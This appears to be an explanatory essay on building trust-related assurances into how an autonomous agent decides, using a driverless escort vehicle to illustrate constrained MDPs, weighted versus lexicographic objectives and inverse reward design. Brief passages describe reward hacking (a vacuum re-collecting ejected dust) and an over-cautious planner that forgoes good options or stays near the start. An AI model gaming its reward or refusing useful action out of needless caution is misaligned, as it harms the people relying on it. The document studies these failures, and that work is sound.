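# Integral assurances: changing how an autonomous agent decides so that people can trust it

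## What an integral assurance is

An assurance is any property or behaviour of an autonomous agent that raises or lowers a person's trust in it. An agent here is a machine that chooses actions to pursue a goal a user has delegated to it. Some assurances are separate from the agent's decision-making, such as a screen that shows its speed. An integral assurance is part of the decision-making, so removing it would change how well the agent does its job. *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, Israelsen and Ahmed's 2019 survey of several research fields, introduced this distinction.

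The running example is an escort mission. A driverless ground vehicle leads a small convoy with an important passenger through a network of roads while a hostile pursuer tries to catch it. Roadside sensors sometimes detect the pursuer, but they cover only parts of the network and sometimes raise false alarms. The vehicle can go straight on, turn left or right, turn back or wait. If it dashes for the exit, it may run into the pursuer. A longer route past more sensors would show where the pursuer is but take more time. A human supervisor watches from a distance, without knowing in detail how the vehicle works. The supervisor can question the vehicle's actions, switch it between an "aggressive" and a "conservative" stance, and pass on sightings of the pursuer.

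### The trust cycle

The supervisor has to decide how much to depend on the vehicle. Trust is a user's willingness to depend on the agent, given what they believe about it. Reliance is what the user then does. Here, the supervisor can approve or reject the vehicle's route, correct its estimate of the pursuer's position, or switch off the autonomy and drive by remote control. The vehicle's next moves follow from those choices and give the supervisor new reasons to trust or doubt it. Israelsen and Ahmed call this loop the trust cycle, and an assurance is anything the agent contributes to it.

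Some experimental evidence supports the link from trust to reliance. In the experiments in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024), people supervised a mobile robot arm that collected objects, and most were more likely to step in when their trust was low. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes surveying a team's trust in its robots before a mission and using the answers to help decide how much autonomy the robots get.

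Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, point out that distrust can reinforce itself, because people who distrust a machine tend not to use it and so never see the evidence that might change their minds. A small difference in initial trust can lead one operator to run everything automatically and another to do everything by hand.

The terms misuse, disuse and abuse, the usual names for reliance that goes wrong, come from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 work on automation. Misuse is over-reliance. Lee and See's example is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and which drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is neglect of a machine that could have helped, as when paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause. They use abuse to mean that designers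 and managers automate a job without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people involved. Israelsen and Ahmed use the word for any inappropriate choice of where to deploy an agent, and Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, an earlier draft of their survey, gives the example of using a quad-copter underwater.

Trust is calibrated when it matches the agent's trustworthiness, or how far the agent deserves the user's dependence. More trust is therefore not always better. If a road network is beyond what the vehicle's planner can handle, a good assurance makes the supervisor less willing to send the vehicle in.

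Israelsen and Ahmed think designers should aim to calibrate reliance rather than trust, because an observer can record reliance. They cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance raised people's reported trust, but their behaviour towards the system did not reflect it. However, reliance is harder to interpret than trust because, as Lee and See stress, workload, self-confidence and lack of time also affect whether someone uses a machine. For example, a supervisor may leave the vehicle alone because they trust it or because they are busy.

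### How the vehicle decides

Building an assurance into a decision requires some way of writing the decision down. The standard one is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the possible states (here, the positions of the vehicle and the pursuer), the actions open to the agent, the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state, and a reward, which is a number the agent collects at every step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the vehicle got there. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action. The best policy earns the largest expected total,

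E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

A designer uses the reward to state what matters. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) retells the escort problem with a doughnut truck and a thieving motorcycle gang. Its illustrative rewards are −100 for each step on the road, −1,000 for meeting the gang and +1,000 for reaching the destination uncaught.

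Suppose a short route takes three steps and a long, safe one takes six. Leaving out the discount, the short route earns 700 if all goes well and the long one earns 400. An ambush at the third step of the short route would bring its total to −1,200. The short route is therefore the better choice if the chance of an ambush is below about 16 per cent. If the penalty for capture is raised tenfold, to −10,000, the vehicle should take the short route only when that chance is under 3 per cent. The change makes the vehicle the supervisor is watching more careful, without adding a display or an explanation.

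An MDP assumes that the agent can see the state, but the escort vehicle cannot see the pursuer. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds observations, which here are the sensor reports, and the probability of each observation in each state. The vehicle's software keeps a probability for each place the pursuer might be and updates these probabilities with every report. Researchers call this set of probabilities the vehicle's belief, and the policy now maps beliefs to actions. A single alarm at a junction makes it more likely, but not certain, that the pursuer is there, because the alarm may be false. The detour past the sensors also has value for the information it provides, which helps the vehicle choose better turns later. Solving POMDPs exactly usually takes too much computing, so engineers use approximate policies.

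### Seven classes, from integral to supplemental

Israelsen and Ahmed sort assurances by "level of integration", the extent to which the agent's core functions depend on the assurance. Supplemental assurances, which leave the agent's decisions unchanged, are at the opposite end from integral ones. In their survey, they arrange seven classes from the literature along a continuum and give an episode from the escort mission for each.

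| Class, most integral first | What provides the assurance | The escort vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Value alignment | Goals and training that match what the user wants | The vehicle has learned its policy with a safe-learning method and handles dangerous situations better than older models did |
| Interpretable models | A decision rule that people can read as it stands | After an unexpected turn, the supervisor looks up the vehicle's decision tree and finds the conditions that led to it |
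| Human-like behaviour | Movements or manners that people read as they would a person's | The vehicle starts towards road A, then takes road B, and the supervisor gathers that something prevented it from taking A |
| User interaction | Information or decisions from the user that the agent works with | The supervisor supplies the pursuer's last known position, and the vehicle plans with it |
| Self-assessment | The agent's own estimate of its limits | Before setting off, the vehicle reports high confidence that its planning software can cope with this network |
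| Information visualisation | A display of processed results | A panel shows how uncertainty in the sensors could affect the mission |
| User assessment | Raw data, or plain observation | The speedometer shows a high speed while the vehicle stands still, and the supervisor concludes that its wheels are spinning |

The first four classes are broadly integral. Self-assessment is the first that is not, because designers can generally separate it from the agent's core functions. Explanations produced after the event belong with it. A decision tree that the vehicle steers by is an interpretable model. But if the vehicle steers by something too complex to read, and a second program produces a simplified account of it, the vehicle will drive the same way even if that account is wrong or missing.

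The two ends of the continuum look quite different to the supervisor. The vehicle in the first row learned by trial and error, with a method designed to avoid irreversible harm while it learned. The supervisor sees this in the driving itself, which is the assurance, rather than on a gauge. If the engineers had trained the vehicle without the safe method, it would follow a different policy and run different risks. In the last row, blanking the speedometer display would leave the vehicle just as stuck.

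The speedometer also helps only because this supervisor has been trained and knows what the combination of signs means. Israelsen and Ahmed acknowledge that user assessment requires considerable optimism about users. It assumes that they form a decent mental model of the agent without help, are similar in ability and experience, and avoid common biases, such as giving too much weight to recent events. These assumptions may be reasonable in a military unit or a factory, but they are much less so for a consumer product.

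Unlike a display, an integral assurance can require the agent to give up reward, time, computing or range of tasks. This loss is called the assurance cost. In the third row, for example, the false start towards road A takes time that a vehicle without the gesture would save. Israelsen and Ahmed accept that human-like behaviour may include actions that are suboptimal for the task, provided they give the user useful information.

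### What building it in can and cannot secure

Israelsen and Ahmed say that designers must include an integral assurance early in the design, but can add a supplemental one much later, even as an afterthought. They also claim that integral assurances influence users more strongly. Designers generally build them to guarantee, as nearly as possible, certain effects on trust and reliance. A supplemental assurance only encourages appropriate reliance, and its effect depends far more on how the user interprets it, so designers should not expect a display to substitute for a safer policy.

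This is plausible, because a careful vehicle stays careful whether or not the supervisor is looking at the right panel, and its driving is evidence of the policy it actually follows. But Israelsen and Ahmed cite no experiment for the difference in strength, and supplemental assurances can also help. Israelsen and colleagues report a study in which 255 people supervised the doughnut truck, and those who received the agent's self-assessments made better decisions about which runs to approve.

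Evidence about users also seems to have been scarcest at the integral end when the survey appeared. The 2017 draft had divided much the same literature into quadrants, according to whether researchers had gathered data on users' trust and whether they had designed their assurances deliberately. Safe reinforcement learning fell into the quadrant for work that did neither. Its researchers wanted safer machines but, as Israelsen observed, did not discuss trust at all. The published survey puts the same work at the integral end of the continuum. That position reflects how deeply such methods are built into the agent, not whether anyone had checked their effect on a supervisor.

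No assurance, not even an integral one, can guarantee that people will rely on an agent appropriately. Israelsen writes in the draft that affecting a user's trust cannot force the user to behave in a particular way. The supervisor may not notice that the new vehicle takes fewer risks, or may mistake its caution at a junction for a fault. People also respond to features that no designer meant as assurances. In Israelsen and Ahmed's example, a user may trust a robot less because it has old tyres, and that impression can cancel the effect of a very good planner.

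### Hard assurances

Engineers in verification and validation use "assurance" differently, to mean structured evidence that a system meets specifications fixed in advance. Israelsen and Ahmed call this a hard assurance. It is usually meant for a certifying authority, and users often cannot relate to it or use it to adjust their trust while the system is running. Their survey covers soft assurances, which are meant to affect a user's trust and reliance.

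Formal methods show the contrast best. An engineer writes a requirement in a logical language, and an algorithm checks whether the system satisfies it. In a predictable setting, the answer is a firm yes or no. An engineer might prove that the escort vehicle's controller never sends it over a closed bridge, but can't prove that the pursuer never catches the vehicle, because the pursuer's movements and the sensor reports are partly random. Israelsen and colleagues note that engineers in such cases often bound the probability of failure instead, and that even this computation scales badly.

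A single system can supply both kinds of assurance. The survey describes a system by Raman and colleagues that lets non-experts specify a robot's task in structured everyday language. If the specification is valid, the system builds a controller that provably meets it. If not, it explains which requirements are inconsistent or impossible to meet. The proof is a hard assurance, and the user can act on the explanation. A proof may make the robot more trustworthy, but a user who never learns of it has no more reason to rely on the robot.

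### Where the continuum gives trouble

The classes are less distinct than they look in a table. Israelsen and Ahmed hold that a single assurance occupies one point on the continuum, yet they list several works in two places. Kahn and colleagues, for example, trained a neural network to estimate the probability that a vehicle will collide and the uncertainty of that estimate, and they penalized collisions according to speed. The vehicle slows down when the risk goes up. The survey lists this work under value alignment, where the assurance is the slowing, and under self-assessment, where it is the uncertainty estimate. The network can fairly be said to give rise to two separate assurances, but their positions on the continuum then depend on how someone divides up the agent, which is a matter of judgement.

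Removing an assurance to see what changes also does not always show whether it was integral or supplemental. Israelsen and Ahmed point out that readable models need not perform worse than opaque ones. Suppose an engineer replaces the escort vehicle's decision tree with an unreadable network and the vehicle escapes as often as before. The tree was supplemental if judged by its effect on performance, but integral if judged by its place in the design, since the vehicle steered by it.

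Components that override the agent at run time fit the classification worst, since none of the seven classes covers them. A safety filter, for example, checks each action the planner proposes and replaces it if it would lead to danger. As with a display, an engineer could add one to the escort vehicle years after the planner went into service, without changing the planner's reward or policy. But the vehicle would then avoid some roads that the planner alone would have taken, and removing the filter would change its behaviour again. A safety filter is therefore an integral assurance by the definition, and a counterexample to the rule that designers must plan for every integral assurance from the start.

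## Three ways to build an assurance into a decision rule

In the doughnut-truck example, a tenfold penalty for capture made the vehicle avoid the short route unless an ambush was very unlikely. Such penalties are one of three mathematical forms that recur in work on integral assurances. Let J_R(π) be the average total reward of a policy π, and J_C(π) its average total cost. The cost measures whatever affects the user's trust, such as the risk of harm or the gap between the agent's plan and the one an observer expects.

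- A weighted sum maximises J_R(π) − λJ_C(π). The weight λ (lambda) fixes how much reward the agent will give up to avoid one unit of cost.
- A constraint maximises J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, where d is the highest cost the designer accepts.
- A strict priority finds the policies with the lowest J_C(π) and then picks the one among them with the highest J_R(π). Researchers call this form lexicographic, because dictionaries compare the second letters of two words only when the first letters match.

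Suppose the escort vehicle can reach the exit by four routes and is rewarded only for saving time. With a weighted sum, it scores each route by adding λ times the risk of capture to the travel time in minutes, then takes the route with the lowest score.

| Route | Minutes | Risk of capture | Score if λ = 40 | Score if λ = 100 | Score if λ = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.10 | 14 | 20 | 40 |
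| B | 13 | 0.04 | 14.6 | 17 | 25 |
| D | 17 | 0.03 | 18.2 | 20 | 26 |
| C | 20 | 0.01 | 20.4 | 21 | 23 |

The agent chooses route A when λ is below 50, B when λ is between 50 and about 233, and C when λ is higher. It never chooses D, because λ would have to be above 400 for D to beat B and below 150 for D to beat C. If a constraint instead caps the risk at 0.03, A and B are ruled out, and the agent chooses D, the faster of the two remaining routes. Under strict priority, the agent chooses C, the safest route, however long it takes.

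The supervisor's switch between "aggressive" and "conservative" could use any of these forms. Raising λ from 40 to 100 would send the vehicle down B instead of A, and lowering the cap from 0.10 to 0.03 would send it down D.

### Why no weight selects route D

An option is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if every alternative that improves on it in one respect is worse in another. The Pareto front is the set of all efficient options. All four routes are on it, because each is slower but safer than the one above it in the table. An 18-minute route with a risk of 0.05 would not be on it, because B is both faster and safer.

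The routes can be plotted on a graph with minutes along the bottom and risk up the side. Minimising a weighted sum is like pushing a straight ruler towards the points from the corner where both are zero, and taking the first point it touches. The weight sets the ruler's tilt. D lies in a dent behind the line that joins B and C, so at every tilt the ruler meets another route first. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) gives the general rule that no linear weighting favours a solution in a concave part of the trade-off curve. An engineer cannot easily check for such a dent beforehand. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position*, a paper on requirements in deep learning, that the check requires knowing the curve near the limit, which means solving the constrained problem first.

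However, the vehicle could do better than D by choosing at random between B and C, taking B on two missions out of three. Its average risk would be 0.03, the same as D's, and its average time would be 15 minutes 20 seconds instead of 17 minutes. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) proves that, with one cost and one measure of safety, a mixture of at most two deterministic policies can reach any point that any mixture can reach. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the best policies for a weighted sum include one at a corner of the front, and that every other point on the front is a mixture of corners. A weight still does not single out the two-to-one mixture, because at λ = 233⅓, B, C and every mixture of them have the same score.

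A supervisor might well prefer D anyway. A vehicle that takes B one day and C the next, in identical conditions, looks erratic, and on the B days its passenger faces a risk above the stated cap. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) makes a similar argument, using the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, and recommends deterministic policies because they are inherently predictable. If the cap is meant to give the supervisor grounds for trust, the extra 1 minute 40 seconds may be worth accepting.

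### Constrained MDPs and the price of a limit

The standard formal model for such limits is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds one or more cost functions to an MDP, each with its own limit. A policy is feasible if its expected total for every cost stays within that cost's limit, and the best policy is the feasible one with the highest expected reward. If the escort vehicle incurs a cost of 1 at capture and 0 at every other step, with no discounting, its expected total cost is the probability of capture. The limit applies to an average over many missions, so a policy can meet a limit of 0.03 even if it leads to capture in three missions out of a hundred.

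When the model is known and small, an engineer can solve it by linear programming, a standard method for problems with linear objectives and limits. For larger problems, the usual approach is to build the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

This looks like the weighted sum, but an algorithm adjusts λ, now called a Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm raises λ when the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, when the agent is below the limit.

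Suppose the cap is 0.03 and λ starts at 0. The vehicle chooses A, whose risk is far above the cap, so λ rises. When λ passes 50, the vehicle switches to B, whose risk is still 0.01 above the cap, so λ keeps rising. When λ passes 233, the vehicle switches to C, whose risk is 0.02 below the cap, and λ falls until the vehicle switches back to B. From then on it alternates between the two. Each mission on C lowers λ twice as much as a mission on B raises it, so the vehicle ends up taking B twice for every C. Its choices over many missions produce the mixture, but no single policy it holds along the way solves the problem.

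In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this. Under certain assumptions, an agent whose multipliers keep adjusting meets its constraints in the long run and earns close to the best possible reward. This guarantee does not hold if an engineer stops the process and keeps the latest policy. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in another place. No fixed combination of rewards ensures that it learns to do this. They therefore treat the multipliers as part of the state and keep updating them while the agent works.

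Ramirez and colleagues report that damping the multiplier's swings can also help. In one small problem with a dented trade-off curve, no fixed weight gave the right answer, but a damped method found it at every limit they tested. Neither remedy makes the learning period safe. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) note in *PROSH* that Lagrangian methods offer no formal guarantee of safety, either during training or for the resulting policy.

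*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) interprets the multiplier as the "price" of violating a constraint. For a vehicle that may mix routes under a cap of 0.03, the multiplier is 233 minutes per unit of risk, or 2 minutes 20 seconds per percentage point. Raising the cap to 0.04 would let the vehicle take B every time and cut the average trip from 15 minutes 20 seconds to 13 minutes. Between 0.04 and 0.10, the multiplier is only 30 seconds per percentage point. Above 0.10 it is zero, because A already complies.

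### What a weight conceals

In this example, setting λ to 100 means that the passenger's capture counts as much as a 100-minute delay. Few supervisors would agree to that if asked, yet this setting leads to the choice of B, which looks reasonable. Even at λ = 230, capture counts for less than a four-hour delay. λ is even harder to interpret when it weights a quantity with no natural unit, such as an observer's surprise.

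Weights also let an engineer relax a requirement without anyone noticing. Lowering λ from 240 to 230 looks like routine tuning, but it moves the vehicle from C to B and quadruples the risk of capture. To get the same result with a constraint, the engineer would have to raise the cap from 0.01 to 0.04, which a supervisor can see and contest. Ramirez and colleagues make this argument about language models. A model that must produce no unsafe responses may end up producing a few in order to be slightly more helpful, even though nobody wrote down that tradeoff.

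*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu et al., 2021) objects that choosing weights leaves engineers to make decisions that belong to the client, such as a government. The engineers have to guess what the client prefers and how a change in the weights will alter the agent's behaviour. Doubling the reward for electricity output, for example, need not double the output. A single score also makes decisions hard to explain. In the paper's example, a robot that has smashed a vase can report only that swerving would have lowered its score by 3.451. With a separate estimate for each objective, it could report that swerving would have spared the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. The owner could then dispute either the estimate or the priority given to avoiding the dog.

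A constraint involves a value judgement too. Lowering the cap from 0.04 to 0.03 adds four minutes to the escort vehicle's journey if it must stick to one route, which can't be seen from the cap alone. A weight sets how much extra time a reduction in risk is worth but leaves the resulting risk to be worked out, whereas a constraint limits the risk and leaves the extra time to be worked out. A constraint usually seems better for an assurance, since the supervisor needs to know the level of risk before relying on the vehicle.

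Suitable weights are also hard to find by trial and error. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a video-game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 per cent of the time. They tried seven penalty weights, and all seven met the requirement. They then added a rule to stay off forbidden terrain 99 per cent of the time and tried all 49 pairs of weights. Only two pairs produced a character that obeyed both rules and still did its job well. When they added a third requirement, not to run out of energy, none of the 343 combinations produced a character that met all three and did its job well.

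Ramirez and colleagues ran a comparable test on a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 per cent. None of the 20 fixed weights they tried came within a percentage point of the target, although they acknowledge that a finer search might have found one that did. When they adjusted a multiplier instead, 15 of 20 step sizes reached the target. The assurance was the same in both cases, but the classifier trained with a multiplier was 84 per cent accurate, against 74 per cent for the one trained with the nearest fixed weight that met the requirement.

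Limits can also be hard to choose. Roy and colleagues mention researchers who had to train an unconstrained agent first to learn what range of costs was normal. They instead use costs that count how often a behaviour occurs, so that the limit is a frequency anyone can understand. Some concerns have no natural threshold. If the supervisor would like a smoother ride, a weight fits that preference better than a limit on jolts.

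### When safety comes strictly first

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, work out what a person must believe for strict priority to be the right form. Their key axiom, "safety first", is that any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than no chance, whatever else is on offer. The classical theory of rational choice assumes instead that a gamble on the worst outcome is always acceptable if the odds are good enough. No single reward number can represent the preferences of someone who holds the "safety first" axiom. Two numbers are necessary, one for the probability of staying safe and one for everything else, and the second counts only when options tie on the first.

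On a short list of routes, a large weight gives the same result as strict priority, since any λ above 233 selects C. But suppose a new route takes three hours and has a risk of 0.0099. Strict priority would select it, adding 160 minutes to reduce the risk by 0.0001. A weighted sum would do so only if λ were above 1.6 million. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict priority suits only goals that people cannot trade off, and that such cases may be uncommon.

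Algorithms soften this with a tolerance. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), the agent separately estimates each action's long-run value for every objective. In each state it discards the actions that fall short of the best on the first objective by more than the tolerance, then chooses among the rest on the second. Applied once to the four routes, a tolerance of 0.02 leaves C and D, and the vehicle takes D. A tolerance of 0.03 also keeps B. In a long task the shortfalls can add up. Skalse and colleagues prove that the total loss on the first objective is at most the tolerance divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loss could be up to ten times the tolerance.

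Strict priority has two advantages over a constraint. First, the designer doesn't need to know beforehand what level of safety is attainable. Second, some policy without randomness is always best from every starting point, as Shakerinava and colleagues prove for finite problems with discounting. Under a constraint, the best policy may need randomness, and because the limit covers the whole mission, the correct turn at a junction can depend on where the mission began, which could baffle a supervisor.

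However, a constraint can show that a task is unacceptable. If the pursuer's position raises the risk of every route above 0.03, no policy is feasible, and a multiplier that keeps growing is often a sign of this. Strict priority would still send the vehicle down the least dangerous road.

### Costs other than reward

The assurance adds three minutes if the vehicle takes route B instead of route A, seven if it takes D and ten if it takes C. It also burdens designers and users in ways that the reward does not measure.

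The amount of computation needed depends on the form. A weighted sum leaves an ordinary MDP, so existing planners and learning algorithms work unchanged. Adding a multiplier increases running time only slightly, by about 5 per cent in one experiment by Ramirez and colleagues and under 2 per cent in another. Under a constraint, finding the best deterministic policy is much harder than finding the best randomised one. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* gives an algorithm that gets close to the best deterministic policy in polynomial time. According to the paper, whether such an algorithm existed had been an open question for nearly 25 years.

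The effort of designing an assurance can easily exceed the computation it requires. Roy and colleagues got nothing usable from their 343 training runs. Israelsen and Ahmed think that the main drawback of a readable model is the work of crafting it, and that designers often build such models for one task and cannot easily transfer them to another. Numerical assurances can also be hard to transfer. A weight that works on one road network may fail on the next, since its effect depends on the scale of the times and risks there. A cap means the same thing on any network, but on a more dangerous one it may leave the vehicle with no mission it can accept.

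Changes to the agent create further work. Suppose a vehicle's caution comes from its weights, and the engineers retrain it with a small added reward for saving fuel. The new policy may differ from the old one at any junction, including those where the pursuer waits, so they must verify the whole agent again. This matters because, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), verification methods have historically lagged years or decades behind new kinds of controller.

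A separate safety filter avoids much of this work. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) describes how such a filter lets designers isolate the unverified parts of a system. But according to *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), one common family of filters keeps its guarantee, whatever proposes the actions, provided the filter observes the full state and has a correct model. The escort vehicle can't observe the pursuer, so it doesn't meet the first condition.

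The most troubling drawback is that the agent and its assurance can fail together. Every risk figure in the table comes from the vehicle's own sensors and its own model of the pursuer. If the sensor beside route D is dead and the software treats the missing signal as an empty road, the planner will underestimate D's risk, and the check against the 0.03 cap will use the same wrong number. The vehicle can then drive into an ambush while satisfying its constraint. Neither a higher λ nor strict priority would help. A planner that searches for low risk even tends to favour routes whose risk the model underestimates.

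In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of agents that plan with learned models of their surroundings, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this common-mode failure. They link it to designs in which prediction, action and evaluation share the same data and internal representations. In their view, the value of a model that judges an agent depends on whether it is sufficiently independent of that agent. For the escort vehicle, independence might mean a second set of sensors, or a supervisor with separate sightings of the pursuer. Both add expense, and the supervisor's sightings help only if the vehicle uses them.

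### When the assurance costs nothing, or pays

An assurance does not reduce the agent's reward if the agent's preferred policy already satisfies it. With a cap of 0.10 or more, the escort vehicle takes A as it would without a cap, and the multiplier is zero. The marker in Roy and colleagues' game came close to this, since the character could look at it most of the time and still reach the goal. The assurance is still useful in such cases, because the cap will start to bind if the pursuer moves and A becomes more dangerous.

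Building in an assurance can also improve performance. One reason is that the reward in the model leaves out what the supervisor does. Suppose the supervisor distrusts the fast route, A, and stops the vehicle for an eight-minute check on half of all missions. A then takes 14 minutes on average, longer than the 13 minutes for B, the cautious route, which the supervisor leaves alone. These figures are invented, but the mechanism is plausible, given that most people in the robot-arm experiments were more likely to step in when their trust was low.

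Added structure can also help engineers find a better policy. Some shields, which block dangerous actions, speed up learning, and some readable policies perform as well as neural networks. Hayes and colleagues describe a wet clutch, a mechanical coupling that should engage both quickly and smoothly. The first researchers to train a controller for it combined the two aims into one reward and got acceptable results. A later team compared policies trained with several ways of combining the aims and found some that were better than the original.

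## Planning when the agent is unsure what its user wants

Weights, caps and strict priorities all operate on a reward and a cost that someone has written down. If the escort vehicle's designer forgot to mention flooded roads, none of these methods will keep the vehicle off them. Other methods assume that the written objective is probably wrong somewhere and make the agent plan accordingly.

### When an agent's values match its user's

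Israelsen and Ahmed define value alignment as a condition on choices. Let U_A(a, s) be the long-run value that the agent's utility function gives to action a in situation s, and U_H(a, s) the value the user would give it. The agent is aligned if, in every situation s,

argmax U_A(a, s) = argmax U_H(a, s),

where argmax picks out the action with the highest value. The two functions need not agree on anything else. A vehicle that values every route at double the supervisor's figure still picks the same routes. A vehicle whose figures are all within a point of the supervisor's may pick a different one if the best two routes are close, though the supervisor then loses two points at most. This is presumably why Israelsen and Ahmed also accept a looser version, in which the two utilities are equal within some tolerance.

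It is hard to write a reward that works in every situation, because the designer has only a few situations in mind and the agent will meet others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways this goes wrong. A negative side effect occurs when the reward leaves something out, as when King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot about his food. Reward hacking occurs when the agent earns reward in a way nobody intended. For example, a vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dust may eject the dust and collect it again.

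The escort vehicle's reward could also have side effects, because it has no term for pedestrians. A vehicle that maximised it would drive along a pavement if that saved a step.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design keeps the designer's reward but treats it as evidence about the true one. A designer who tests a reward in some training setting will probably settle on one that produces good behaviour there. The written reward is therefore evidence only about how to value things that appeared in that setting.

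To make this precise, describe each route ξ (xi) by a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of steps on grass and on dirt. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, w·φ(ξ). The designer writes the weights w̃ for a training world M̃, while the true weights are w*. Let φ̃ be the average features of the routes an agent would take in the training world if it followed w̃. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the designer as

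P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The product w*·φ̃ is how well the training behaviour scores by the true weights, so designers are more likely to write rewards that work well in training. The number β (beta) expresses how good they are at this. If it is zero, the written reward carries no information. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that any particular set of weights w is the true one:

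P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ [exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)] × P(w).

P(w) is the probability of w before the agent sees the written reward. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ̃) over all the rewards the designer could have written, each with its own φ̃, so that weights under which every route looks good get no automatic advantage. Computing Z exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible reward, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either sample a limited number of rewards or use a formula from inverse reinforcement learning. That method infers a reward from demonstrations.

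Suppose the escort vehicle's training network had no fords. Candidate rewards that differ only in their weight on fords produce identical training routes, so the written reward gives no evidence for one over another. Suppose three candidates remain equally likely, in which crossing a ford is worth −8 points to the supervisor, 0, or 5 because it hides the vehicle's tracks. On a real mission the vehicle comes to a ford, and going round it is worth −3 points. Crossing is worth −1 on average, so a vehicle that maximised expected reward would cross. Its uncertainty makes no difference, because planning this way with the whole distribution gives the same result as planning with the average reward.

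The planner in *Inverse Reward Design* instead draws a sample W of rewards from the distribution and scores each step by the worst of them:

ξ* = argmax Σₜ min w·φ(sₜ), with the minimum taken over the rewards w in W.

The planner counts the ford as −8 and chooses the detour. But rewards have no natural zero, so "worst" needs a reference point. If the planner compares everything with the starting position, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. Comparing with the average features of the training routes worked best in a preliminary test.

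Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran their main experiment in Lavaland, a simulated grid on which a robot should reach a target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava, a terrain the designer had not anticipated. They compared their robot with one that took the written reward literally, and counted the runs in which each robot entered a lava cell.

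In two easy versions, the robot had an indicator for every terrain. In one, lava was a new terrain. In the other, two sensors whose readings had always matched in training gave different readings for lava, one registering it as grass and the other as the target. The robot using inverse reward design reliably avoided lava in both. The harder versions had no lava indicator, and each cell produced 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. The robot received the designer's values (+1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass) through either a regression on 1,000 examples of familiar terrain or a classifier. With the regression, the results were much like those of the easy versions. With the classifier, all methods did much worse, because a classifier trained without lava may label some of it as the target.

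These results are encouraging, but they come from tests with a simulated designer who makes exactly the kind of mistake that the method assumes. The method also works only if the true reward, or something close to it, is among the candidates. If the robot saw terrain only as colour values, no weighting of red, green and blue might come close to what the designer wanted.

### What caution gives up

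A planner that avoids lava because it is unfamiliar will also avoid an unfamiliar giant pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit. In the ford example, the detour wastes 3 points if the ford is harmless and gives up 8 if the ford is useful. A supervisor who knows that the water is only ankle-deep will see the vehicle take a needless detour, and may well trust it less.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would solve the problem. In a later method, active inverse reward design, a person sees several candidate rewards and picks the one that leads to the best behaviour on a training map. The method then updates the probabilities using Bayes' rule. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) extends this to maps the agent meets in use. The program collects these maps into batches, chooses the query whose answers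 it predicts will be most informative, and gives the person that query once for each map in the batch.

On 12-by-12 grids, the single-map method came close to the best achievable reward after about 50 queries but never identified the true reward function. The batch method identified it after six queries about five maps each, or after one query about ten maps. Since the person answers separately for each map, the batch method needed 30 or 10 answers, compared with about 50 for the single-map method to come close to the best reward. When each new batch also introduced unfamiliar features, the batch method needed about 40 answers.

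Liampas kept a cautious planner running while the agent learned. When the features were unfamiliar and the agent was very uncertain, the cautious planner's reward had about half the variance of an ordinary planner's. But it collected far less reward, and on some maps it preferred to stay near the start. The shortfall disappeared at about the point where the ordinary planner became optimal too, so caution reduced reward most in the period when it was useful. Liampas calls the problem "blindness to success", and notes that in an extreme case, a heavy penalty on uncertainty leads the agent to prefer a harmful action with a certain outcome to a good one with an uncertain outcome.

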